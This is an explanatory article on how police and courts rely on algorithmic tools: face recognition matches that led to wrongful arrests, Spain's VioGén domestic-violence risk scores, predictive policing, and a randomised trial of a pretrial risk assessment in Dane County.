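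Penda's records allow a closer check because they include both the software's output and the officer's final notes. When staff reported a safety problem, reviewers could assess whether the advice had caused it, had failed to prevent it, or would have prevented it if the officer had followed the advice. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the advice directly caused harm. This check relies on staff reports, so it can miss a patient who gets worse at home and goes to a different clinic.

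## How do face recognition matches lead to the arrest of innocent people?

A face search gives detectives the names of people who look like someone on camera. The detectives then have to find out whether any of those people committed the crime. By January 2025, eight people in the United States were known to have been wrongly arrested after a face search. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that in all eight cases police had no independent evidence linking the person to the crime.

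### From a camera still to a list of names

The search begins with a still from a camera, called the probe image. Software finds the face in this image and converts it into a set of numbers called a template. It compares this template with those of all the photographs in a gallery, which usually come from police custody or driving licences. It gives each comparison a similarity score and lists the faces with the highest scores.

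The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, is helping Robert Dillon, a Florida man, sue over his arrest. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) notes that a face recognition search can return a list of hundreds of faces, and that the right one may be far down the list.

An analyst or detective then chooses a face. In Michigan, a trained examiner named Jennifer Coulson picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of possible matches for a man who had stolen watches. "I loved his facial hair growth pattern", she later testified. Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours, but he was not the thief. The order of the possible matches can also mislead the person choosing. The Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners made more false matches among the prints a computer had placed at the top of the list.

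The accuracy of a match depends heavily on the probe image. A custody photograph shows a person facing the camera in good light, but a shop camera may catch the same face from the side, in shadow or half covered. The template then reflects the shadow and the angle as well as the face, so the culprit's own photograph may score lower than a stranger's. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told the Post that the software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but that nobody has independently tested it the way police use it, with poor stills and an officer choosing from a list.

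### How many false matches does a large gallery produce?

Even a very accurate system makes mistakes if it compares one face with millions of others:

expected false matches = gallery size × false match rate

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the system's threshold. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that British police run about 25,000 searches a month against around 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The rates in this table are assumptions, because the real rate varies with the threshold and the quality of the still. The last column also assumes that the culprit is in the database in half of searches, and that the system finds him in nine out of ten of those.

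| Assumed false match rate | Expected false matches per search | Share of all matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 190 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1 million | 19 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.9 | 19% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.19 | 70% |

Even at an error rate of one in a million, about 98% of the matches would be wrong. The table gives equal weight to all matches above the threshold. A culprit who is in the gallery will usually score higher than the strangers, so an officer who takes only the top face should be wrong less often. But when the culprit isn't in the gallery, the top face is always a stranger's.

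For the same reason, a "93% match" does not mean that the police can be 93% certain they have found the culprit. The manufacturer chooses the scale for the similarity score, and some systems use zero to 1,000. The probability that a match is the culprit depends on how many other people scored as high and how likely the culprit is to be in the gallery. Suppose a search returns five people with a score of 93% each. Their chances of being the culprit cannot add up to more than 100%, so they average 20% at most. If there is a 50% chance that the culprit is someone else, the average falls to 10%.

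### Robert Dillon and the witness who was certain

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The account of what the police did next comes mostly from Dillon's lawsuit and has not yet been tested in court.

An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran images of the suspect, apparently these photographs, through a face recognition program. In December he told the investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, that they showed a "93% match" to Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. The complaint alleges that the sergeant didn't mention how many other people the search had returned or how high they had scored. O'Connell called Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville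 Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose.

In January 2024, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who wrote that she was 100% sure the man was Dillon. More than two months had passed since that night, when she had been busy and had not heard everything the man said to the girl. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl.

The manager's answer added little evidence beyond the face recognition match. In a photo lineup, police place the suspect among "fillers", other people who resemble him. If a tip led police to an innocent suspect, a witness has no special reason to choose him. But a suspect found through a face search is in the lineup because he looks like the culprit. The fillers are chosen to look like the suspect, so they probably resemble the culprit less than he does. A witness who remembers the culprit well may therefore choose the suspect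 even if he is innocent.

In a hypothetical example, a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent one found through a tip 10% of the time, so her choice multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike found through a face search, she might pick him 50% of the time, and her choice multiplies the odds by only 1.2. If the chance of guilt was 20% before the lineup, her choice raises it to 60% when the suspect came from a tip, but only to 23% when he came from a face search. A detective who treats both lineups as equally strong evidence counts the resemblance twice, as the doctor did with the blood test.

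Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that if the lookalike is close enough, "of course they're going to pick him." By April 2026, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU had listed 14 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States, at least seven of which came after a witness picked the false match from a lineup.

Evidence unrelated to Dillon's face was more useful, and it pointed away from him. The manager had described the man as a regular customer, but Dillon lived 300 miles away. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the three days around the crime. This is weak evidence, since a car can easily avoid the cameras, but it should have prompted another check. The customer had probably ordered by phone app, so McDonald's might have had his name or payment details. The complaint alleges that O'Connell never asked for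 them, and that he omitted the licence plate search, the "regular customer" remark and Dillon's denial from the warrant application.

A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October.

The agencies involved blame one another. Jacksonville Beach police said that only the State Attorney's Office decides whether to issue a warrant, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the first version of the lawsuit. The Jacksonville sheriff said he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as grounds for an arrest, but his own sergeant had supplied the 93% figure. The amended complaint adds that the sheriff's office wrongly arrested Jalil Richardson,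 of Charlotte, North Carolina, who spent nearly three months in jail after another false match.

The first complaint also named the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs a face database that police across Florida use. According to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), his office responded that search results are "never 'matches'" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to treat a search result as grounds for an arrest. The amended complaint no longer names the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant or specifies which program produced the match.

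### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake ID

A woman used a fake ID in a series of bank frauds around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the ID photograph through their face recognition software, which pointed to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. The Fargo detectives who sought Lipps's arrest wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with surveillance images of the woman in the bank, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

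Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, pointed out that the face on a fake ID may not belong to the person carrying it. If the fraudster had used a picture of Lipps, the software could have matched the photograph correctly and the detectives would still have had the wrong woman.

Lipps became a suspect after a Fargo detective compared the bank's video with her social media pictures and driving licence, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). Lipps says in her lawsuit that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the video. She also says that she had never been to North Dakota and that bank records eventually showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

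Lipps was in custody from 14 July to 24 December 2025, or 163 days, but the face match may not account for all of that time. In FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, Fargo police say that Tennessee arrested her for a probation violation, and that they don't know whether she stayed in jail there because of the violation or because of delays in her extradition. But Yu and Wessler say that federal marshals arrested her on Fargo's warrant. Tennessee told North Dakota on 20 October that she was ready for transport, so at least the last nine weeks seem to have been due to the Fargo case. In North Dakota she could not pay a bond of $100,000.

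Zibolski admitted in March 2026 that his department had made mistakes. He apologised for the damage to public trust, but did not apologise to Lipps because the investigation was still open. Prosecutors had dismissed the charges "without prejudice", meaning they could refile them. Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September. Fargo has asked a federal judge to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

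### Kimberlee Williams and one search in three counties

In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated bank customers in Maryland and withdrew thousands of dollars. The bank's investigator sent a camera still to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. Neither the bank's memo to police nor the court papers showed who had run the search or how many other faces it had returned.

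The ACLU (2026), which represents Williams, describes the investigation in a letter to the police chief of Montgomery County, Maryland. One of his detectives wrote in April 2020 that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and that he wanted "a separate verification". As far as her lawyers can tell, the only check that followed was by a second detective, who compared her old arrest photographs with the bank's images and thought they showed the same woman. He also noted that she had been arrested in Oklahoma for writing bad cheques. His application for charges said that the bank's investigator had "developed Williams as the suspect" and didn't mention face recognition, so the court had no way to know how weak the identification was.

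Police in two other counties knew even less. The bank told them that it had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, who was already a suspect in Montgomery County. So one search by an unknown person led to charges in three counties, and the charges in each county seemed to support the others.

Williams was arrested on 23 June 2021, when guards at a military base in Oklahoma checked her ID, and she spent almost six months in three jails. Montgomery County dropped its case in October, but she was then jailed in Prince George's County. Prosecutors dropped the last charges on 17 December. Location data on her Facebook posts put her in Oklahoma at the time of the first withdrawals, and her criminal record showed that she worked there and had no previous contact with Maryland. This is her lawyers' account, though prosecutors did drop the charges in all three counties. Montgomery County police had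 no policy on face searches in 2021. Under their current policy, a search result is not a positive identification.

### Alvi Choudhury and error rates by ethnic group

Thames Valley Police in England searched the national database for a man who had committed a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes. The software matched him with Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer of South Asian heritage who lived about 100 miles away in Southampton. Police arrested Choudhury at home, apparently in January 2026, and held him for almost ten hours. He had offered them evidence that he was at work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. He told Wilding and Booth that the man on camera looked about 18 and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard.

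Choudhury's photograph was in the gallery only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out. The second arrest added another photograph, and he fears it will lead to a third arrest.

The force apologised for Choudhury's distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. It said officers had relied on their own visual assessment after the software produced the match. That check has the same weakness as a lineup, because a false match is bound to look something like the suspect. The force had also told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology".

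Tests partly support that suspicion. Research for the Home Office, which became public in December 2025, found that at certain settings the national system produced false positives for 5.5% of black faces, 4.0% of Asian faces and 0.04% of white faces. These are probably shares of searches, not of single comparisons, since 4% of 19 million comparisons would be 760,000 false matches. If so, 1,000 searches for Asian people who are not in the gallery would produce about 40 false leads, and 1,000 for white people would produce fewer than one. A hundredfold difference is like moving up two rows in the table above, from a system whose matches are mostly right to one whose matches are nearly all wrong. The gap may be smaller at other settings. The Home Office says it is developing a new system with a better algorithm.

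American government tests in 2019 also found that some programs were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and Black people than white men. Age and sex also affect error rates, and the ACLU's letter cites tests in which some algorithms were over 3,000 times more likely to produce a false match for older Black women than for younger men from Eastern Europe. These are the worst results for particular programs, some of them now several years old, and are weak evidence of how accurate any one police force's software is today.

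Face recognition software could harm some groups more than others even if it were equally accurate for everyone. A gallery of custody photographs contains people police have arrested, including by mistake, so a group that police arrest more often will supply more of the false matches. Seven of the eight people in the Post's count were Black. Some of the cases made public since then, including Williams's, involve white people.

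### How often do police skip the checks?

The Post identified 75 American police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. For 17 departments, the records were too vague to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23, 15 had arrested people without independent evidence, in most cases against department rules. Police called an unchecked result a "100% match" in one report.

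A single arrest without other evidence was enough to put a department among the 15, so the two-thirds figure is not the share of arrests after a face search that lack such evidence. Departments that keep and release detailed records may also not be typical. Not everyone arrested this way is innocent. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests. One of the four people pleaded guilty, and the other cases were still pending. The local prosecutor said he trusts officers to judge whether two photographs show the same person.

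Most of the checks that police failed to make before the wrongful arrests were simple. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another man. Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver that year even though his arms were covered in tattoos that the suspect didn't have. Trevis Williams, arrested in New York in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted.

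The longest detention in the Post's investigation followed an attack near St. Louis, where two men beat a security guard on a train platform. A detective ran a face recognition search on a blurred still of a man in a hood and a surgical mask, though the program's manual called for a high-quality image. Christopher Gatlin was one of the results. The guard had a brain injury and told police that he hardly remembered the attack. When shown six photographs, he first pointed to another man, then chose Gatlin after a detective encouraged him to picture the men in a stocking cap. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In February 2024, a judge watched the video of the lineup and excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the case the following month.

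A correct match can also lead to a wrongful arrest. In Miami, police used face recognition to correctly identify Jason Vernau in a bank's video. The video showed him cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500. Someone else had cashed a fraudulent one for $36,000 that day, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Vernau spent three days in jail. Checking the time stamp on the transaction would have revealed the mistake.

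### What do police gain, and how many arrests are wrong?

Police credit face recognition with helping to solve many difficult cases. The best-known is the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which led to more than 1,200 convictions. Federal investigators gathered a lot of other evidence, including phone locations and social media posts, so it's unclear how much face recognition achieved alone. But the case shows that a match can be useful when investigators treat it as a starting point.

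The arithmetic supports this use. Under the assumptions in the table, each person in the gallery has about a one in 38 million chance of being the culprit before the search. At a false match rate of one in a million, a match raises that chance to about one in fifty. This saves a detective a lot of work, though about 49 of every 50 people matched would be innocent.

Ordinary police work also leads to wrongful arrests. Mistaken witnesses contributed to 986 American exonerations since 1989, more than a quarter of the total, and most of those cases did not involve face recognition. If a face search replaced a vague description or an unreliable tip, and officers then checked the result, it could reduce the number of innocent people in jail, but nobody has measured whether it does.

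To judge how much officers rely on these matches, researchers would need to know how many matches officers reject and how many of those were correct. Few departments keep records of their searches, so there are only anecdotes. For example, West Fargo detectives investigating a similar fraud had the same lead to Lipps as the Fargo police, but they charged nobody because they "did not have enough evidence".

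The rate of wrongful arrests is also unknown. Dillon's amended complaint lists 15 publicly known cases in the United States but leaves out Vernau. Florida's database alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, according to the first version of the complaint. Dividing the known cases by the number of searches would understate the risk, because most searches presumably lead to no arrest. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher than 15. When the Post published its investigation, only seven states had laws that explicitly required police or prosecutors to disclose a face search, and police reports often said only that a suspect "has been identified".

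Some cases take years to emerge. Gatlin's arrest became public after more than three years and Williams's after almost five. Both had their charges dismissed. An innocent person who pleaded guilty to get out of jail, without learning that the case had begun with a face search, would probably never be counted.

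## What happens when police rely on software to judge danger?

Police also use software to estimate what someone will do next. An alibi or a fingerprint can disprove a face search match, but not a prediction. The largest such system is Spain's VioGén, which since 2007 has estimated how likely a man who attacked or threatened his partner is to do it again. Police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems.

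### From 35 answers to a level of protection

When a woman reports her partner, an officer interviews her, looks for other evidence and answers 35 questions. These include whether the man used a weapon, whether his threats have become worse in the last six months, and whether she has told him that she wants to leave. The program gives each answer a fixed weight and adds them up, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a critical study by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms. The Interior Ministry has not disclosed the exact formula.

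Until 2025 the total put each woman at one of five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. At the lower levels, police mainly made follow-up calls. Women at higher levels could get patrols near their homes and a place in a shelter, and those at extreme risk got a round-the-clock guard. In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation to estimate the risk of a killing. It can raise the level automatically and alert judges and prosecutors, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020).

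New rules abolished the negligible level from 30 June 2025. The table shows the protection these rules require, from the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), and case numbers from *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026). Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Active cases, 31 October 2026 | Main police measures | Next assessment within |
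|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 | Emergency numbers, safety advice, calls or visits | 60 days if a court order is in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | 16,405 | Occasional patrols at home, work and the children's school | 30 days |
| High | 1,026 | Frequent checks on the man's movements, request for an electronic tag | 7 days |
| Extreme | 20 | Permanent guard for the woman, intensive monitoring of the man | 72 hours |

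Officers can raise the level but not lower it. An override can therefore correct a false negative but never a false positive.

### What does 95% acceptance mean?

Officers kept the program's risk level in about 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study cited in BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. Eticas concludes that the algorithm, not the police, determines how much protection a woman gets. The 95% figure predates both the lethality calculation and the current rules.

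Acceptance is also a poor measure of agreement here. An officer who thinks the level is too high cannot lower it, so he counts among the 95%. Officers also answer the questions themselves, so one who believes a man is dangerous may already have answered "yes" where the evidence was unclear, and would then have no reason to change the result.

Keeping the program's risk level does harm only if raising it would have been better. Researchers can't tell how often that was the case from the acceptance rate alone. They would also need the officer's own estimate from before the program gave its answer, and a record of what happened to the woman. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies AI's influence on decisions, has suggested that people should state their decision before seeing the AI's.

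Raising the level also has a downside, because an officer who raises everyone's level takes patrols away from the women in most danger. This is part of the harm of a false positive in the threshold rule described earlier. A police commander in Seville told the New York Times, in a 2024 investigation that The Star republished, that about 20 new cases arrive every day and that his force couldn't protect every victim. In some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women.

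### Do the killings show that the scores are wrong?

The investigation found judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. The program had scored 55 of them, or 56%, as negligible or low risk. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner. It refused to release the scores of all 247 women killed after an assessment since 2007, so nobody outside the ministry can check whether the 98 are typical.

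More than half of the 98 women killed were in the two lowest risk groups, but those groups made up 83% of active cases. If the scores had nothing to do with who was killed, about 81 of the women should have come from them. By this calculation, women rated medium risk or above were killed at nearly four times the rate of the others, even though they had more protection.

This calculation depends heavily on the 83% figure, which describes active cases in 2024, while the killings come from reports published between 2010 and 2022. Levels tend to fall as time passes without a new attack, so the share of women who start at a low level may be smaller. If that share were 60%, the 55 deaths would be almost the number expected by chance. A leaked judicial document from 2014 is less favourable to VioGén. Of the 15 women killed that year after reporting their attacker, 14 had a low or "non-specific"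 level, which is no better than chance even if 83% is the right share.

The base rate makes some of these deaths unavoidable. About 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 were killed after an assessment. Take 100,000 women, of whom 30 will be killed, and assume the proportions above:

| | Women | Killed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible or low | 83,000 | 17 | 1 in about 4,900 |
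| Medium, high or extreme | 17,000 | 13 | 1 in about 1,300 |

Even a much better tool that put 24 of the 30 deaths in the upper group would leave six among women rated low risk. Police who guarded all 17,000 women in the upper group day and night would be guarding more than 16,900 who would not have been killed even without protection.

Non-fatal repeat violence is far more common than killing, so it provides a better test. About 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. The program ranked these two groups correctly, but "negligible" was a bad name for a group in which about one woman in twelve reported further harm. The ministry says that about 15% of all cases involve a repeat attack. If that figure counts the same events over the same period, the rate among women rated at medium risk or above must be between 20% and 49%. All these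 figures leave out women who were attacked again and told nobody.

### Who could have corrected a low score?

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack in their flat near Madrid. The VioGén software rated her risk as low, and police accepted the rating. The officers could have gathered better information. Neighbours had heard her scream and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but they told the Times that police never interviewed them. Hemid was tired and wanted to end her own interview. She later won a restraining order, which her husband largely ignored. Her brother-in-law says he asked her lawyer for help and was told that police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven weeks after the beating.

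Judges receive the score too, and can give a woman protection that the police did not. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to court near Seville with a black eye the day after VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The judge refused a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's clean record. Her husband stabbed her to death about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state. The officer's report and the score come from the same police interview, so a judge who treats the score as a second opinion may be counting that interview twice.

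Lina, who lived in Benalmádena, Spain, went to the police in January 2025 because her former partner was threatening her. The VioGén software rated her at medium risk. A court in Málaga refused her request for a restraining order, and she died on 9 February when her home burned down. Police arrested her former partner, who had allegedly let himself in with his key.

Her score was higher than most women's, so the problem was partly the response that a "medium" score required. An officer had to contact her again within 30 days, and she died before that. If she had been rated high risk, the deadline would have been a week. The court had the best chance to protect her, because an order could have kept him away from the flat. It is unclear whether the score affected the judge's decision. Another judge in Malaga, Maria del Carmen Gutiérrez, told the BBC that she treats VioGén as one element among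 several. She sometimes grants orders to women rated low risk and sometimes sees no danger to women rated high risk.

### Is VioGén better than an officer's own judgment?

The ministry calls VioGén's contribution to reducing violence an "incontestable fact". Its main evidence is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. But the 2004 law that led to VioGén also changed much else about how Spain deals with violence against women. The percentage could also have fallen because more women now report less serious violence, without anyone becoming safer. Juan José López Ossorio, who helped create the system, says that further violence becomes much less likely once a woman is under police protection. That may well be true, but it is evidence that protection works, not that VioGén's formula allocates it well.

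A 2017 study by López Ossorio's team, which runs VioGén, reported area-under-the-curve values between 0.658 and 0.8 for the system, similar to those of the pretrial instruments described earlier. The study shows that VioGén has some ability to predict, but it doesn't show that officers would have predicted worse without it.

The better argument for VioGén is that it guides or replaces the judgment of officers who may lack experience. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who advises the programme, says that investigations used to depend on each officer's experience. A young officer on a night shift may not know that a recent separation is a warning sign, but the form requires him to ask about one. The system also keeps track of women who move to another region. Ángeles Carmona, who headed the judiciary's observatory on domestic violence, recalls a man in Seville who wore an electronic wristband after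 VioGén rated him high risk. Police saw the signal moving quickly towards the woman's home and broke in as he was suffocating her with a pillow.

Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared such tools, called VioGén "among the best things available" in 2020. He has since said that its effectiveness remains unclear, and told the BBC that there are no good answers about how police and courts use it. The ministry has rarely given academics access to the data. In 2018 Eticas offered to audit the system confidentially and for free, but the ministry did not act on the offer, so Eticas relied on interviews with women and on public records. More than 80% of the women it interviewed described problems with the questionnaire, often because they were in shock when they answered it. López Ossorio dismisses the audit because it did not use VioGén's data, but the ministry controls access to those data.

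### What has changed since the overhaul?

The government announced VioGén 2 in January 2025, and officials said it had long been planned. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that police must now enter more information about each woman. Officers also have up to 72 hours to revise the form, so they can find a neighbour or a medical record and replace "don't know" answers. They must tell the woman her risk level and the main reasons for it. Only 35% of the women in the Eticas study had known their level.

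Abolishing the negligible level is partly a change of name. The new rules acknowledge that women at that level sometimes suffered serious attacks, and define "low" as roughly the risk faced by the average woman who reports violence. But women rated low risk still receive mostly advice and phone calls, and 84% of active cases are rated low.

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of VioGén 2, and the number of killings can't serve as one. Ministerio de Igualdad's *Principales datos Diciembre 2025* counts 48 women killed by partners or former partners in 2025, and Elia reports 47 by 23 November 2026. Only 13 of those 47 had previously reported their attacker, so most of them had no risk score. Eight had restraining orders in force when they died.

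In October 2026 the Madrid region asked for an urgent review of VioGén's algorithms because only 1% of active cases are rated at high or extreme risk, according to López Quiroga (2026), in *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*. That 1% is already over 1,000 women, and its small size is not itself a sign of error, because accuracy depends on whether the right women are in it. The ministry has since announced a new assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control, as RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026) reports. The new indicators respond to an old complaint by Eticas that the form gives too much weight to physical violence. Officials developed the new risk factors after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings, but the next government will have to introduce them, according to Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno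 ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*.

Better questions won't help much if nobody has time to follow up on the answers. VioGén 2 recommends that courts examine potentially lethal cases further, but Bolaños (2026) reports in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* that the expert units that assess victims are overloaded or don't yet exist.

### Predicting crime by person and place

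Chicago's police tried to predict shootings with a list of people likely to be involved in one, as attacker or victim. RAND, an American research institute, studied the 426 people on an early version from 2013. They were no less likely to be shot or killed afterwards than similar people not on the list, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and some officers seem to have used the list to find suspects. The city abandoned the list in 2019.

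Other programs predict where crime will happen. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. Crime is rare in a small area during a single shift, so a low rate alone doesn't prove that the software predicted worse than an experienced sergeant would have. The police could have made that comparison with their own crime reports, but they seem to have had little reason to, since a captain said that officers hardly used the predictions.

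Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and some of its staff and patents went to SoundThinking, which sells its own software for planning patrols. Police elsewhere still use the method. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that 32 police forces in the United Kingdom had used predictions about places and 11 had used predictions about individuals.

Researchers have rarely studied how officers treat such predictions. In *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024) let 60 people in Milwaukee use a program that maps hotspots from past crimes. The program spreads each crime over the surrounding area and adds up the results. Users choose how widely to spread each crime, which can make the hotspots grow, shrink or merge. Residents and technical experts tended to change the settings and compare maps, while the seven law enforcement participants often accepted the first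 map they saw.

That may be automation bias, but seven people are too few to say much about police in general. The officers also paid more attention to landmarks and district boundaries than to the predicted hotspots, so perhaps they accepted the first map because they didn't intend to rely on it.

### A snack bag and a football match that never happened

On 20 October 2025 a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's crisp packet for a gun. Police arrived with their weapons drawn and handcuffed the student, 16-year-old Taki Allen. Omnilert, which makes the software, said it had worked as intended, because its purpose is to flag possible weapons for people to check. The school system's security staff had checked the images and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not realise this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for help.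 The police could also have asked to see the image before they approached Allen, though officers who believe a student is armed have a strong reason not to wait.

In Britain, West Midlands Police advised on whether supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match at Aston Villa in November 2025, and the local safety group barred them. The police file mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told members of parliament that the force did not use AI and blamed an internet search. In January 2026 he admitted that the claim had come from Microsoft Copilot, a language model assistant, and he retired within days.

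The officer who used Copilot, the senior officers who approved the file and the members of the safety group could each have found the mistake in a minute by looking up West Ham's past fixtures. A review by the chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, found that the force had sought evidence to support a ban it already favoured. A story about earlier trouble fitted that view, which may be why the police did not check it. The safety group had reason to assume that the police had checked their facts. The invented match was only one item in the file, and the group might have barred the supporters without it.

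## Do judges follow pretrial risk scores, and do decisions improve?

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. She may release him on a promise to return, add conditions such as supervision or drug treatment, require money as security, or, in some places, keep him in jail. The hearing often takes only a few minutes. Its legal purpose is to make sure he comes to court and to protect the public until then. Guilt and punishment are decided later.

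A formula might well help with such a narrow task. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine learning model to predict which defendants would misbehave after release. In their simulation, jail populations could have fallen by 42% with no change in crime if the model had made the bail decisions, according to Albright (2025) in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. But the simulated model decided alone, while in a real court the judge sees a score, hears about the case and makes the decision herself.

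### From nine facts to a recommendation

The philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures funded the development of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the nine-factor score introduced earlier. The factors cover age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or sex. The PSA rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime on separate scales from 1 to 6, and uses a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. The designers derived each factor's weight from about 750,000 earlier cases.

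A separate formula, the Decision Making Framework, turns these results into a recommendation and proposes a level of supervision. It takes account of state law and also local policy, so two counties could give the same person the same scores but opposite recommendations.

### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, considered the PSA partly because of concerns about racial disparities in its courts. Before adopting it for everyone, the county agreed to a randomised trial. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) describe the results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court commissioner, who acts as the bail judge, received the scores and the recommendation in a random half of first hearings. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer also saw them in those hearings, and nobody saw them in the rest.

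The main choice was between a signature bond, which costs the defendant nothing, and cash bail, which he must deposit to get out. This choice doesn't always determine who stays in jail, since some people pay cash bail, and another authority may want someone held despite a signature bond.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. They could work out the formula's recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it.

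| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula and judge both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Formula and judge both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Formula chose cash bail, judge a signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Formula chose a signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| **Agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

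Seeing the formula's recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% of cases to 75.5%, an increase of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2 points). Most of the agreement was therefore not due to reliance on the formula.

With the PSA, the judge imposed cash bail on about 28 more of the people for whom the formula recommended it, and about 21 fewer of the rest, than she would have without it. The tool thus changed roughly one decision in twenty. These changes almost cancelled out, so cash bail was about as common with the PSA (25.6% of defendants) as without it (25.2%).

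The shift was larger for some high-risk defendants. In the full trial, people who scored 5 for new crime got a signature bond in 58% of cases without the PSA and 45% with it. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference, rising from 19% to 30% of cases, while the share of cases with higher bail hardly changed.

None of this had a measurable effect on outcomes. Before their cases ended, 28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other group committed a new crime. Danser and colleagues also found no significant differences in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

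### Why did outcomes stay the same?

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in this county. Defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. This comparison is only suggestive, because it leaves out anyone who stayed in jail throughout.

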